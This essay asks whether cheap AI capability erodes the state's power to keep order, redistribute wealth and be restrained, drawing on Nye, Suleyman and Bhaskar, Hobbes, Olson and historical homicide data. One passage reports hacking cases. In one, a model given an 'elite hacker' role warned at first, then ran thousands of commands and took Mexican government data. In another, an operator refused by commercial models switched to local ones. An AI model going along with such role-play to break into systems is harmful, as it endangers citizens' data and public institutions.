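# Whether the spread of AI capability weakens the state's power to keep order

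## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect its spread to weaken the state. They argue that states keep order because nobody inside their borders can match them in force, money or organisation. AI could give companies, armed groups and individuals comparable capabilities, and a government that no longer outmatched them would struggle to keep the peace, enforce its laws or move wealth from rich to poor. The argument combines an old theory of why states exist with a newer forecast about who will benefit from AI. Both have critics, and other writers fear the reverse, that AI will make rulers too strong for anyone to restrain.

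Satellite photography went through a change of this kind before AI did. In the 1970s only the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph any place on earth at a resolution of one metre. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, served in the State Department at the time. In *The Future of Power*, a talk on his book of the same name, Nye (2011) recalled that the capability cost billions of dollars and was a deep secret. By 2011 anyone could look at such pictures for free on Google Earth. The United States still had its satellites but had lost the advantage of being almost alone in having such pictures.

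### The basic terms

A state is an organisation that makes and enforces binding rules over a territory and its people. The sociologist Max Weber defined it by its monopoly on legitimate violence, meaning that only the state may use force or license others to use it, and most people accept this. A state can keep this monopoly despite plenty of crime, because few people think the gangs in their neighbourhood have the right to use force. State capacity is a state's ability to do what it decides to do, such as collect taxes, police streets and enforce judgments. A state can hold the monopoly and still lack capacity. For example, a government with no armed rival may be unable to find out what its citizens earn.

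A non-state actor is a person, company, armed group or network that acts without being part of a government. The category is very wide. At Chatham House in 2011, Nye cited Oxfam as a good non-state actor and al-Qaeda as a bad one. The companies that build AI are also non-state actors.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, so the models that qualify change as new ones come out. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, but once it releases the weights, it cannot do this for copies that run on other people's machines.

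### Nye's two shifts of power

Nye used the satellite example to illustrate one of two large shifts he saw in this century. The first, power transition, moves power from one state to another. His main case was what he called the recovery of Asia. In 1800 Asia had more than half of the world's people and more than half of its output. By 1900 it still had more than half of the people but only about 20 per cent of the output. The second shift, power diffusion, is "the movement of power from governments, whether East or West ...". History offers many transitions to study, but Nye said we know nothing about diffusion at this speed.

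In *Cyber Power*, Nye (2010) proposed that falling prices spread capability. When something becomes much cheaper to do, people who could never afford it start doing it. Computing became a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 2000, but how far prices fall depends on the domain. Pirates can work the waters off Somalia, but no private group can control an ocean, because that takes carriers and submarine fleets. On the internet, a criminal could rent a network of hijacked computers for a few hundred dollars and use it to overwhelm someone's systems.

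Nye (2011), in the preface to *The Future of Power*, wrote that "power diffusion may be a greater threat than power transition", and pointed out that a non-state actor killed more people in New York on 11 September 2001 than Japan had killed at Pearl Harbor. He called this the privatisation of war. He still expected governments to remain the most powerful actors, but on a stage that had become more crowded and harder to control.

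Nye's account does not settle the AI question, for two reasons. First, he was writing about world politics, and largely about the difficulties of American foreign policy, while the AI argument is about whether a government can keep order at home. Second, the abilities that had become cheap by 2011 were mostly finding, sending and storing information. In a summary of their book *The Coming Wave* for the Next Big Idea Club, Bhaskar and Suleyman write that computers and the internet were about broadcasting information, while the new technology is "all about doing".

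### The grand bargain and the dilemma

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. Their book *The Coming Wave* (2023) starts from what they call the grand bargain, in which citizens let the nation state hold a monopoly over the right to use force and expect peace, order and public services in return. Citizens also expect the state to put new inventions to use while keeping their harmful side effects small. A government that cannot do this has failed on its side of the bargain, even if it has a large army.

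Suleyman and Bhaskar think that AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones) will put the bargain under immense strain, and they name four features that make these technologies hard to contain:

- Asymmetry: a small actor can have effects out of all proportion to its size.
- Hyper-evolution: the technology improves very quickly, so rules written for one version soon face another.
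- Omni-use: the same tool serves a great many purposes, good and bad, which makes a ban expensive for everybody.
- Autonomy: systems increasingly act without a person directing each step.

Asymmetry bears most directly on the state's lead over everyone else. Bhaskar and Suleyman write that the powerful technologies of earlier eras mostly belonged to governments or a small rich elite, because a steam-powered factory, an aircraft carrier or a nuclear power plant was so hard and costly to build. They expect AI to be available to nearly everyone. But they expect power to centralise as well as decentralise, producing vast new companies and stronger authoritarian governments while also enabling groups to live outside traditional social structures.

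From this they derive a dilemma. If governments leave access open, someone will sooner or later cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a huge cyberattack. If governments impose controls strict enough to prevent that, the surveillance required will create a dystopia. They argue that giving up the technology would also fail, since stagnant societies have tended to be unstable and to collapse. That leaves a "narrow path" between openness and closure, and they think the odds of staying on it shrink as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful.

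Much of the argument depends on the words "sooner or later". Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that each kind of catastrophe may be unlikely. But small risks add up over time. A constant risk of one per cent a year, to use an illustrative figure, comes to about 40 per cent over fifty years. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk doesn't fall because defences never catch up, and that assumption needs its own argument. Suleyman admits that, as a builder of AI, he is biased on whether any of this matters.

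### Five premises

To get from cheap AI to a breakdown of order that leaves people worse off, one needs five premises:

1. States keep order because they outmatch everyone inside their territory.
2. AI makes powerful capabilities cheap.
3. Non-state actors gain from this faster than states do.
4. States cannot adapt in time.
5. Nothing else would do the state's work as well.

A person can believe any one of these premises and doubt the rest. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only about 33 per cent. But the premises are linked (the faster private groups gain, the less time governments have to adapt), so that person's figure should probably be higher. If some of the premises are false, the result is a different danger.

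The idea that states keep order by outmatching everyone else goes back to Hobbes and Weber. "Outmatch" can mean that the state would win any open contest for control, or that it can prevent or punish any particular act of violence. Al-Qaeda in 2001 could kill thousands of people in the United States but had no prospect of governing a single American town. An AI tool that helps people carry out hidden, one-off attacks therefore threatens public safety well before it threatens the state's hold on territory. The premise that order depends on superior force may also be wrong altogether. If people obey mainly because they think the rules are fair, or because their neighbours obey, a state could lose much of its superiority in force and still keep order. AI would then weaken order by eroding consent, for instance through the flood of misinformation that Suleyman and Bhaskar also predict.

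Much of the recent evidence that AI makes powerful capabilities easy to obtain comes from hacking. Claims Journal (2026) reported research by the Israeli security firm Gambit on an unknown user of Anthropic's model Claude. The user told the chatbot in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, and over about a month took 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. According to the report that Schneier quoted in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the model gave warnings at first but went on to execute thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic later banned the accounts. TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT to breach government agencies* described a single attacker who breached nine agencies, with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, generating and running roughly 75 per cent of the remote commands.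 Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* instead described a small group, though either would be far fewer people than an intelligence agency employs.

Banning accounts does not stop every attacker. Cybernews reported in *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* that the security company Acronis had traced attacks on hundreds of organisations in eleven countries to one operator using twelve AI agents, rented processors and open-source tools. Commercial models helped the operator build the infrastructure but refused the offensive work, so the operator switched to weaker models run locally. The refusals evidently hindered the campaign but did not end it.

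Gambit and Acronis are security companies, so they have a reason to make threats sound large. These cases are also limited as evidence, because copying tax records does not stop a treasury from collecting tax, and making hacking cheaper does not necessarily make tanks cheaper. If powerful AI stays expensive, perhaps because the best systems need data centres that very few can afford, the advantage would go to the governments and handful of large companies that own them. The worry would then be power concentration.

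Low prices do not narrow the state's lead by themselves, since the police can buy the same tools as gangs. If AI doubles what a gang can do and triples what the police can do, the gang becomes more dangerous but weaker relative to the police. So the argument holds only if non-state actors gain faster than the state, and the evidence for that is thin. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a threat report in which Anthropic found that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. One operation in that report, a workshop where Chinese undergraduates made hacking tools, fits the premise well. The report also includes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, which fits much less well.

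An attack on Taiwan's government points the same way as the Russian case. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that the attacker mapped 21 connected systems, cracked 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records in roughly four days. Many observers suspected China, though Taiwan has not confirmed who was responsible. One security executive noted that the operators used publicly available agent software instead of custom government tools. If a state was behind the attack, states are adopting cheap public tools too. None of these cases shows whether states or their challengers gain faster from AI. If states do, their lead holds or grows, and the danger is a government that its own citizens cannot restrain.

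If states adapt in time, the disorder will be temporary, and the practical problem is how to shorten it without building the surveillance state on the other side of Suleyman and Bhaskar's dilemma. Nye's history of nuclear weapons gives a rough idea of how long adaptation has taken before. He counted about twenty years from the first nuclear explosion to the first successful arms control, thirty to the first bilateral agreements between the superpowers, and forty until their leaders jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. In 2011, he thought the world had made about as much progress on cyber conflict as it had on nuclear weapons by 1950. In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Gardels draws a further difficulty with AI from Suleyman's book, which is that widely distributed technologies erode the legitimacy of the authorities that would have to control them. A government that is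 losing trust will find it harder to win consent for licensing, audits or monitoring.

All of this could be true and people might still be no worse off, provided something else did the state's work equally well. Nye described observers who welcomed the decline of the state and expected markets, non-profit bodies and voluntary online communities to take over many of its functions, with people joining and leaving by contract. He called such transformations "still fanciful". Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave* for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, accepted that the new technologies need containing but denied that the nation state is the only means of doing it. They argued that containment must be international and that countries would have to give up some sovereignty to achieve it, possibly as far as forming a world government. A world government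 would still stand above every private group, so their proposal keeps the idea of a superior power but places it above the state. Voluntary communities face a harder problem, because they would have to restrain their own strongest members with no superior power to call on.

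## How are states supposed to keep the peace, restrain the powerful and redistribute wealth?

The best-known case for a superior power comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. Chapter 13 begins with the claim that people are roughly equal in their ability to kill one another. The weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining forces with others who feel threatened. Nobody is therefore strong enough to be safe alone, and almost everyone can hope to get what someone else has.

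### Keeping the peace

Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, where people fight for gain; diffidence (an old word for distrust), where they fight for safety; and glory, where they fight for reputation, sometimes over as little as a smile. Distrust matters most for the theory because it can start a fight between people who would both prefer a quiet life. A farmer who doesn't want his neighbour's land can't be sure that the neighbour doesn't want his. If the neighbour strikes first, the farmer may lose everything, so it is reasonable for the farmer to strike before he does. The neighbour can reason the same way, and each knows that the other can.

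Hobbes defined war as the whole period in which people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. He compared it to foul weather, which can last for days with only a shower or two of rain. Much of the damage comes from the threat of fighting, since nobody plants, builds or ships goods when somebody stronger may take the proceeds. Hobbes didn't think the whole world had ever lived like this, but he cited civil wars as evidence of how people live once they lose a power they all fear. He told readers who thought him unfair to human nature that they locked their doors at night despite having laws and armed officers to protect them.

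A simple hypothetical game makes the reasoning precise. Two farmers, Anna and Ben, live side by side with no government, and each can attack or refrain from violence. The numbers represent how well each farmer does, counting crops, injuries and anything else they care about.

| | Ben refrains | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna refrains** | 5 each | Anna −20, Ben 8 |
| **Anna attacks** | Anna 8, Ben −20 | −10 each |

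If Ben refrains, Anna gets 5 by refraining and 8 by attacking. If he attacks, she gets −20 by refraining and −10 by attacking. Attacking is better for her either way, so game theorists call it her dominant choice. Ben faces the same payoffs, so they both attack and get −10 each, though each would have got 5 if both had refrained.

Greed is part of the motive to attack here, since a lone attacker comes out 3 ahead. Suppose instead that a lone attacker gets only 4, so neither farmer gains by robbing a peaceful neighbour. Fear can still make them fight. If Anna thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Ben will attack, refraining is worth 2.5 to her on average and attacking is worth 2.6. With these payoffs, she attacks whenever she puts the chance above about 9 per cent, because her worst outcome is being attacked unprepared.

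If a state is added to the original table and fines an attacker 20 with probability *q*, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 8 − 20*q* on average. This falls below the 5 from restraint once *q* passes 15 per cent. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither farmer gains by attacking if each expects the other to refrain. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium too. If Anna expects Ben to attack, attacking is worth −10 − 20*q* to her, which beats the −20 from restraint until *q* reaches 50 per cent. Above 50 per cent, restraint is dominant, meaning it is Anna's better choice whatever she expects Ben to do.

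When *q* is between 15 and 50 per cent, order still depends on what people expect of each other, but the state makes trust much easier to sustain. At a *q* of 30 per cent, Anna refrains only if she thinks Ben is more than 57 per cent likely to refrain. At 40 per cent, that threshold falls to 29 per cent. Two towns with the same police and penalties could therefore have very different levels of violence, and a rumour that the neighbours are arming could make the peaceful town violent.

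The probability *q* has two parts, because the state must find out who attacked and then be able to make that person pay. In Hobbes's terms, a weak man with a secret plot is hard to identify, and weak men who join forces are hard to overpower. A state that identifies 60 per cent of attackers but can overpower only one in five of them has a *q* of 12 per cent, which is too low to help. A state with an invincible army has the same *q* if it identifies only 12 per cent of attackers. Heavier penalties can compensate up to a point, because deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by *q*. A fine of 40 would halve both thresholds, but no fine deters a person who is certain of staying anonymous.

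Anna and Ben meet only once in the game, but real neighbours meet for decades and can retaliate next year for an attack this year. The American economist Mancur Olson thought this was why very small societies manage without a state. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, noted that hunter-gatherer bands usually have 50 to 100 members and normally keep order by voluntary agreement. Each family receives a large share of the benefits of peace, and each can make clear that it will cooperate only if the others do. This counts against Hobbes's belief that the peoples of America who lacked governments were living in a state of war. Olson expected voluntary order to fail in a society of a million, though, because a person who acts to keep the peace there bears all the risk and receives about a millionth of the benefit.

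In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that small alliances can't keep people safe. When both sides are small, a few extra men can decide the outcome, which tempts one side to attack. No fixed number makes a group safe, because safety depends on how the group compares with the enemy it fears. A large crowd is no safer if its members disagree about how to use their strength, and a temporary alliance breaks up once the common enemy has gone. Promises don't protect people unless someone can enforce them, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes concludes that people must hand their power to one man or one assembly, strong enough to frighten all of them into keeping their agreements.

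### Where the monopoly comes from

Hobbes's sovereign has the kind of power that Weber (1919) later used to define the state in *Politics as a Vocation*: a monopoly on legitimate violence. Weber defined the state by this means rather than by its purposes because rulers have taken up almost every task at some time and no task belongs to states alone. A government could hold this monopoly and use it to terrorise its subjects, so meeting the definition does not guarantee peace.

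Weber did not think that force explains most obedience. People may also obey out of custom, out of devotion to a leader, or because they accept that the rules are legally valid, and they hope for rewards as well as fearing punishment. The people who apply the force have to obey too, and Weber called the fear of losing pay and honour the decisive bond between rulers and their staff. Under feudalism that bond was weak, because a vassal paid for the government of his own district and brought his own weapons, so he already had an army if he rebelled. A modern official does not own the money, buildings or weapons he uses, so a general who rebels has to persuade the state's army to follow him.

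On Weber's account, princes created the modern state by taking control of these private armies, offices and revenues. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the American sociologist and historian Charles Tilly (1985) described the same process as a form of crime, comparing early European states to protection rackets. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people for protection from it. Many governments did much the same by provoking or inventing foreign threats and taxing their subjects to meet them. Their own demands were often the largest threat to those subjects' livelihoods. Rulers were also hard to distinguish from criminals in practice, since kings commissioned pirates and hired bandits in wartime, and discharged soldiers often became bandits.

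Tilly described how the monopoly grew out of this without anyone planning it. A lord who wanted to defeat his rivals abroad needed men, food and money, so he taxed the people he controlled. To tax them he had to crush or buy off the local magnates who stood in his way. Taxing and subduing people left behind tax offices, courts and police forces, which made the next war easier to fight. In England the Tudors disbanded the great lords' private armies, demolished their fortresses and discouraged them from settling disputes by violence. In France Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of Louis XIII, began a similar campaign in the 1620s. By the later eighteenth century most European monarchs commanded permanent forces far larger than any other armed organisation in their territory.

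If Tilly was right, states fought for centuries to become stronger than everyone else inside their borders, and for much of that time they governed through armed magnates who might change sides. He presented the argument as tentative, limited it to Europe and admitted that the essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". The argument weakens the idea of a social contract more than it weakens Hobbes's case for a common power. Hobbes allowed that a sovereign could gain power by conquest as well as by agreement, and the fine in Anna and Ben's game deters an attacker however the person who collects it came to power. Tilly's comparison of states to protection rackets raises a bigger question about how much a state will charge for protection, since a protector with no competitors can charge what he likes.

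### Restraining the powerful

The economic historian Frederic Lane, whose work Tilly discussed, expressed that question in numbers. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but can extract 75 million in taxes. Lane called the remaining 25 million tribute, the profit from a monopoly of force. The size of the tribute depends on who controls the government. Citizens would want protection at the lowest cost, while a king would want the largest tribute. Soldiers or officials who ran the government for themselves would raise its costs by paying themselves high wages. People can therefore predict little about how a state will treat them from its dominance over criminals and rebels. They also need some restraint on the people in charge, and on any private group strong enough to capture the government.

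*Violence and Social Orders* (2009), by Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast, offers an account of that restraint. It argues that in most of history several powerful people each commanded some armed followers, rather than a single ruler commanding a single army, and peace lasted only while none of them preferred to fight. The usual solution was to share out privileges, such as the only right to trade in salt or the income from a port or a bishopric. These privileges yielded rents, meaning income above what their holders could earn in open competition, and a war would put the rents at risk. The book calls this arrangement a limited access order, because the rents exist only while most people cannot enter the protected trades or set up organisations of their own.

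An invented example shows why such a bargain can hold or break. Two lords each receive rents of 10, and a war would cost each of them 6 and give the winner all 20. If their chances are even, fighting is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to each, so both keep the peace. If a new weapon raises one lord's chance of winning to 90 per cent, fighting is worth 18 − 6 = 12 to him, and he will attack unless his share of the rents rises to at least 12. The other lord would do well to accept 8, since he can expect −4 from a war. A change in relative strength can also lead to war when it leaves neither lord dominant. If each believes that he is the one with the 90 per cent chance, each will want at least 12, and there is only 20 to divide.

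This kind of peace restrains the powerful mainly for each other's benefit. A peasant outside the coalition pays more for salt and may have no court to turn to. North, Wallis and Weingast contrasted this arrangement with "open access orders", where anyone who meets impersonal requirements may start a company, a party or an association, and where the political system controls the army. They thought that once elites had reliable legal rights among themselves, organisations that outlived their founders, and joint control of the military, they might find it profitable to extend the same rights more widely. In their view, few societies had completed the move to open access, so the restraint that citizens of rich democracies take for granted is historically unusual.

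Olson argued that such restraint begins with a stalemate. An absolute ruler can promise to respect property and contracts, but by definition no judge can hold him to it. People who overthrow an autocrat usually set up another autocracy, because the position is so lucrative. Olson expected a different result only where force and resources are so dispersed that no leader can defeat all the others. His main case was England in 1689. The civil wars had produced no lasting winner, and none of the groups that had helped to remove James II could rule alone. Their best option was a parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights to protect them from one another.

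He added that dispersed power produces shared government only if the rival groups live mixed together, or if small territories could not survive on their own. Where each group holds its own district, its leader can rule it as a petty autocrat. The same amount of dispersion can therefore lead to a parliament in one country and to rule by local warlords in another.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a more general theory of this balance in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They compared the power of the state with the power of society, meaning people's ability to organise, resist and hold officials to account. When society is far stronger, the state is an Absent Leviathan, too weak to keep order or provide basic services. A state far stronger than society is a Despotic Leviathan, which society cannot restrain. Between them is the narrow corridor, where each side is strong enough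 to check the other. Staying inside it takes continual effort, because society must get better at monitoring the state as the state becomes more capable.

*AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay from the American think tank FAI, illustrates the theory by comparing Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both have mountains and strong local loyalties. Switzerland gives its 26 cantons wide autonomy but has working institutions and often comes first in rankings of freedom. In Afghanistan, insurgents could retreat to the hills, and loyalty to clans got in the way of impersonal law. The weak state left an opening for the Taliban to provide order through religious repression. The comparison suggests that a country can divide power widely without having a weak state. It also shows that one of the two dangers can lead to the other, because people whom the state fails to protect may end up under a harsh ruler.

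The main difficulty with the corridor is measuring how strong a society is. Tax revenue gives some idea of a state's strength, but no comparable figure exists for society. If an observer judges a society strong because its government behaves well, the theory can explain any country in hindsight but predict very little. It is more useful when the observer can identify specific sources of strength, such as trade unions, independent courts or citizens the army would be reluctant to shoot.

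### Redistributing wealth

Peaceful and law-abiding states can still leave their poor with nothing, and for most of history taxation moved wealth towards rulers. Olson's theory of the stationary bandit explains why such rulers did not take everything. He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he also took their money by force. A roving bandit takes whatever he can carry, because anything he leaves behind will go to the next bandit. A bandit who settles down and drives off the others can come back every year, so he gains if his victims have a reason to plant crops. He therefore takes only part of the harvest and protects them from thieves and murderers.

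Olson argued that a self-interested ruler picks the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. Suppose that output is 1 − *t* when the tax rate is *t*, so that people produce 1 unit if the ruler takes nothing and nothing if he takes everything. His revenue is the rate times the output, *t*(1 − *t*). It is largest at *t* = 1/2, where the economy produces half of what it could and the ruler takes half of that, or 1/4. At a rate of 60 per cent he would collect only 0.24, so it is in his own interest to limit the tax.

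A ruler who earns market income will tax less. After tax, private incomes add up to (1 − *t*)². If the ruler receives a quarter of that, his total income is *t*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *t*)²/4, which is largest at *t* = 1/3. Output is then 2/3 instead of 1/2. He collects less tax than before (2/9 instead of 1/4), but the increase in his private earnings more than makes up for it. Olson used this reasoning to compare autocrats with democratic majorities. A majority earns a large part of the national income, so it also loses when a tax damages the economy.

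In this example, a ruling group that earns half or more of all private income would tax only to pay for roads, courts and other public services. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved a general version of this result. They called a majority "super-encompassing" if its share of market income is so large that it redistributes nothing to itself. By the same reasoning, Olson calculated that a lobby whose members earn only one per cent of the national income has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society a hundred times what the lobby gains.

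All this depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. Suppose an estate is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to stay for another thirty years gains more by taxing it, but one who expects to fall within five years gains more by seizing it now, since he would collect at most 50 in tax. In the extreme case, a settled ruler who expects to lose power immediately behaves like a roving bandit. A challenge to the state's dominance can therefore harm people before any fighting starts, if it convinces the ruler that he will soon lose power.

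*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also objected that Olson's account relies on rulers who act like profit-maximisers, and that Stalin and Mao did not. Olson had acknowledged that dictators want military power, prestige and larger territories, and that the Soviet Union spent much of its output on such aims. A ruler who wants revenue for an army still has a reason to keep his taxpayers alive and working, but one who cares more about remaking society or destroying possible enemies may give up that revenue. The theory is weakest for such rulers, who have done some of the greatest harm.

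Even at its best, the stationary bandit's self-interest does little for the poor. Redistribution in Olson's model means transfers to whoever rules, and a bandit who limits his take may still take half of the harvest. Ordinary people receive transfers only if they join the ruling group, and those already in it have a reason to keep them out. Yet in the nineteenth century most Western elites gave the vote to poorer people, who could be expected to use it to tax the elites.

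*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains the extension of the vote as elites' strategic choice to prevent unrest and revolution. Elites could have offered money instead, but Acemoglu and Robinson's later paper on the same theory, *Theory of Political Transitions*, points out that the threat of revolt is often temporary. It may rise in a recession or after a lost war, and then fade. A promise of continuing transfers is therefore not believable, because the rich will have no reason to keep it once the threat has passed.

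Suppose that the poor could revolt successfully in one year out of ten, and that a revolution would make them better off by 10 a year from then on. In the dangerous year the rich could raise at most 40 to buy them off. That averages 4 a year, so the poor would do better to revolt. The rich could comfortably pay 12 every year, which would be better for the poor than a revolution, but in nine years out of ten nothing would force them to pay it. Giving poor people the vote solves the problem because the new majority sets taxes in quiet years as well as dangerous ones, so the poor can believe a promise of 12 a year.

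The argument implies that the poor would have less need of the vote if they could threaten revolt every year, because the rich would have to keep paying them. Elections matter most to people whose power comes and goes, because elections turn a brief advantage into a lasting one. The vote is harder to withdraw than a payment, but it can be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Robinson noted that Latin American armies have often staged coups specifically to reduce redistribution. So the commitment to redistribute lasts only while the people who benefit from it, or their allies, can defend it.

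The events of 1848 fit this theory. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how revolutions broke out that year in France and parts of Germany, and democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. This sequence supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because liberal ideas were crossing the same borders as news of the uprisings. Elites may also have had motives other than fear. Olson thought that excluded groups in England could bargain for the vote partly because people who already had it did profitable business with them. This still gave ordinary people some power, because they could withhold that business. On either account, redistribution depends less on how strong the state is than on what ordinary people could do to those who run it.

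### The tension between the three functions

Hobbes argued that peace requires a state that nobody can resist, but restraining the powerful and redistributing wealth depend on people who can resist it. These requirements are compatible if they concern different opponents. Suppose a state has a strength of 100, its strongest gang has a strength of 10, and half the population acting together would have a strength of 200. The state can then punish any gang but still has to listen to a mass movement. Weber's point about obedience helps explain how this can happen in practice. Police officers who will readily arrest a robber may refuse to fire on half of their own city, so the state is weaker against a large part of its people than its weapons would suggest.

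The effect of a new source of power therefore depends on who gets it. If the gang's strength rises from 10 to 110, the state can no longer keep the peace, and citizens are no better able to restrain their rulers. If the mass movement grows stronger while the gang stays weak, rulers face more pressure to share wealth and power, and the police can still do their job. If the state's strength rises from 100 to 300, it can still keep the peace, but its rulers no longer need to fear the people.

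Mass movements also have to form before they can restrain anyone. Olson warned that people do not overthrow an autocrat merely because they would be better off without him. Each rebel risks death for a tiny share of the benefit, so most people wait for others to go first. A ruler can therefore stay in power even if he is much weaker than his subjects combined, provided he can find and punish the few who start to organise. The fine on Anna and Ben also depended on detection, and a state that gets better at identifying robbers will usually get better at identifying protest organisers too.

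## Does the historical record show that states do this?

If Hobbes was right, killing should have become rarer where states grew strong and should become more common again where they collapse. Europe has the longest written record for testing this, with some court and coroner records of violent deaths going back to the thirteenth century.

### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

In 1278 royal judges in London dealt with 145 homicides reported over the previous 25 years. London had perhaps 40,000 people, so the rate was about 15 killings a year per 100,000. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) combines about 390 local estimates like this one, drawn from more than ninety publications, with modern national statistics. Its European averages are 32 per 100,000 for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 for the fifteenth, 19 for the sixteenth, 11 for the seventeenth,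 3.2 for the eighteenth, 2.6 for the nineteenth and 1.4 for the twentieth. The fall seems to have started in England and the Netherlands. Sweden's rate fell later and faster, and Italy's did not drop steeply until the middle of the nineteenth century.

Old court records miss many killings. In Amsterdam, perhaps only one homicide in ten brought a suspect to court. If early courts missed more than later ones did, the homicide rate fell even more than the records show. Better medicine can make the fall in violence look larger than it was, since victims who would once have died now survive. But in seventeenth-century Castile about 37 per cent of victims died immediately, so even if modern hospitals could save all the others, the rate would fall only to 37 per cent of its old level. Most of the decline Eisner found also came before doctors could do much for a stab wound.

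The German historian Gerd Schwerhoff and his colleagues dispute the medieval homicide figures in *Hard numbers?* (Schwerhoff, Seebröker et al., 2021). They point out that England has almost no usable records between about 1350 and 1559. For Nuremberg, one historian left out every year with no recorded killings and arrived at rates between 20 and 65. With those years included, the average over eighty years is 7.5, but Eisner's database has 20. Two places in the Swedish kingdom had rates of 100 and less than 1 at about the same time. Eisner's data also omit several northern districts with low rates, and Schwerhoff and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to treat the highest available number as the most realistic. Online charts can hide these problems. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) assigns each of Eisner's rates to the midpoint of its period, so a figure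 for several decades looks like a measurement for one year.

These objections weaken the evidence for a medieval peak more than the evidence for the later decline. Cologne's register of unusual deaths gives a homicide rate of 10.7 for 1468–1481 and 8 for 1699–1718, so the city became only slightly safer in more than two centuries. But 8 is almost six times the European average for the twentieth century. In Kent, where the historian James Cockburn traced indictments from 1560 to 1985, the rate fell about tenfold, from between 3 and 6 to between 0.3 and 0.7. A large decline probably happened, though it may have started later and from a lower level than Eisner's averages suggest.

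It is less clear that states caused it. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in the 1930s that kings turned warlike nobles into courtiers, that trade made people depend on one another, and that self-control spread down from the court. Some legal history fits this. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher who stabbed another butcher for insulting his family paid a fine for "honorable manslaughter" and went on to live respectably. Between 1480 and 1530, the city stopped accepting the defence of honour as an excuse for killing.

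But homicide did not fall fastest where rulers had the most force. Medieval and early modern Italian cities were heavily policed, with one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, yet they stayed violent. England had weak armed forces and little central bureaucracy, and the Low Countries were a loose association of largely independent units, yet both became peaceful early. Eisner concluded that the decline was associated more with trust and the state's legitimacy than with coercion. People's acceptance of the state's monopoly on force seems to have mattered at least as much as the force itself.

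### Societies with and without states

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a much longer comparison in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), relying heavily on compilations by the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley and the economist Samuel Bowles. Our World in Data's *Data review* (2013) lists the individual societies. Keeley's figures for violent deaths per 100,000 people a year range from 20 among the Andaman Islanders to 1,450 among the Kato of California in the 1840s. His figure for Germany between 1900 and 1990, which includes both world wars, is 160. Pinker also combined 21 archaeological cases and found that war caused an average of 15 per cent of deaths.

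The anthropologist Brian Ferguson (2013), in *Pinker's List*, called these cases cherry-picked. One has no killings, and he argued for dropping six more, for example because a single violent death does not prove there was a war. Even the famous cases are uncertain. At Jebel Sahaba in Nubia, 24 of 59 skeletons lay with stone fragments that the excavator interpreted as parts of weapons, but another specialist counted only 4 violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons. The Our World in Data review checked Pinker's sources, consulted his critics and found that he had included everything the sources contained. Ferguson and the review may both be right, because Pinker could have included every case from sources that themselves favour massacre sites.

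Other anthropologists have argued that contact with states caused much of the warfare that travellers saw among tribal peoples. Gat (2015) replied that warfare was extensive before any such contact. In about 1325, well before Columbus, attackers at Crow Creek in South Dakota killed more than 500 villagers, over 60 per cent of the population.

Thomson and Halstead, in *Violence Before Agriculture*, tried to get round the selection problem by casting a wider net. They assembled 13,732 skeletons from before farming and separately looked at the recent hunter-gatherer groups most likely to resemble those people. Pinker (2022), in *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, accepts that their work lowers his estimates and gives their results as follows:

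| People | Violent deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---|
| Subsistence farmers in small-scale societies, observed by anthropologists | 595 |
| Early farmers without states, from skeletons | 277 |
| Hunter-gatherers, observed by anthropologists | 124 |
| Peoples before farming, from skeletons | 103 |
| The world in the twentieth century | 75 |
| The world in the twenty-first century so far | 8 |

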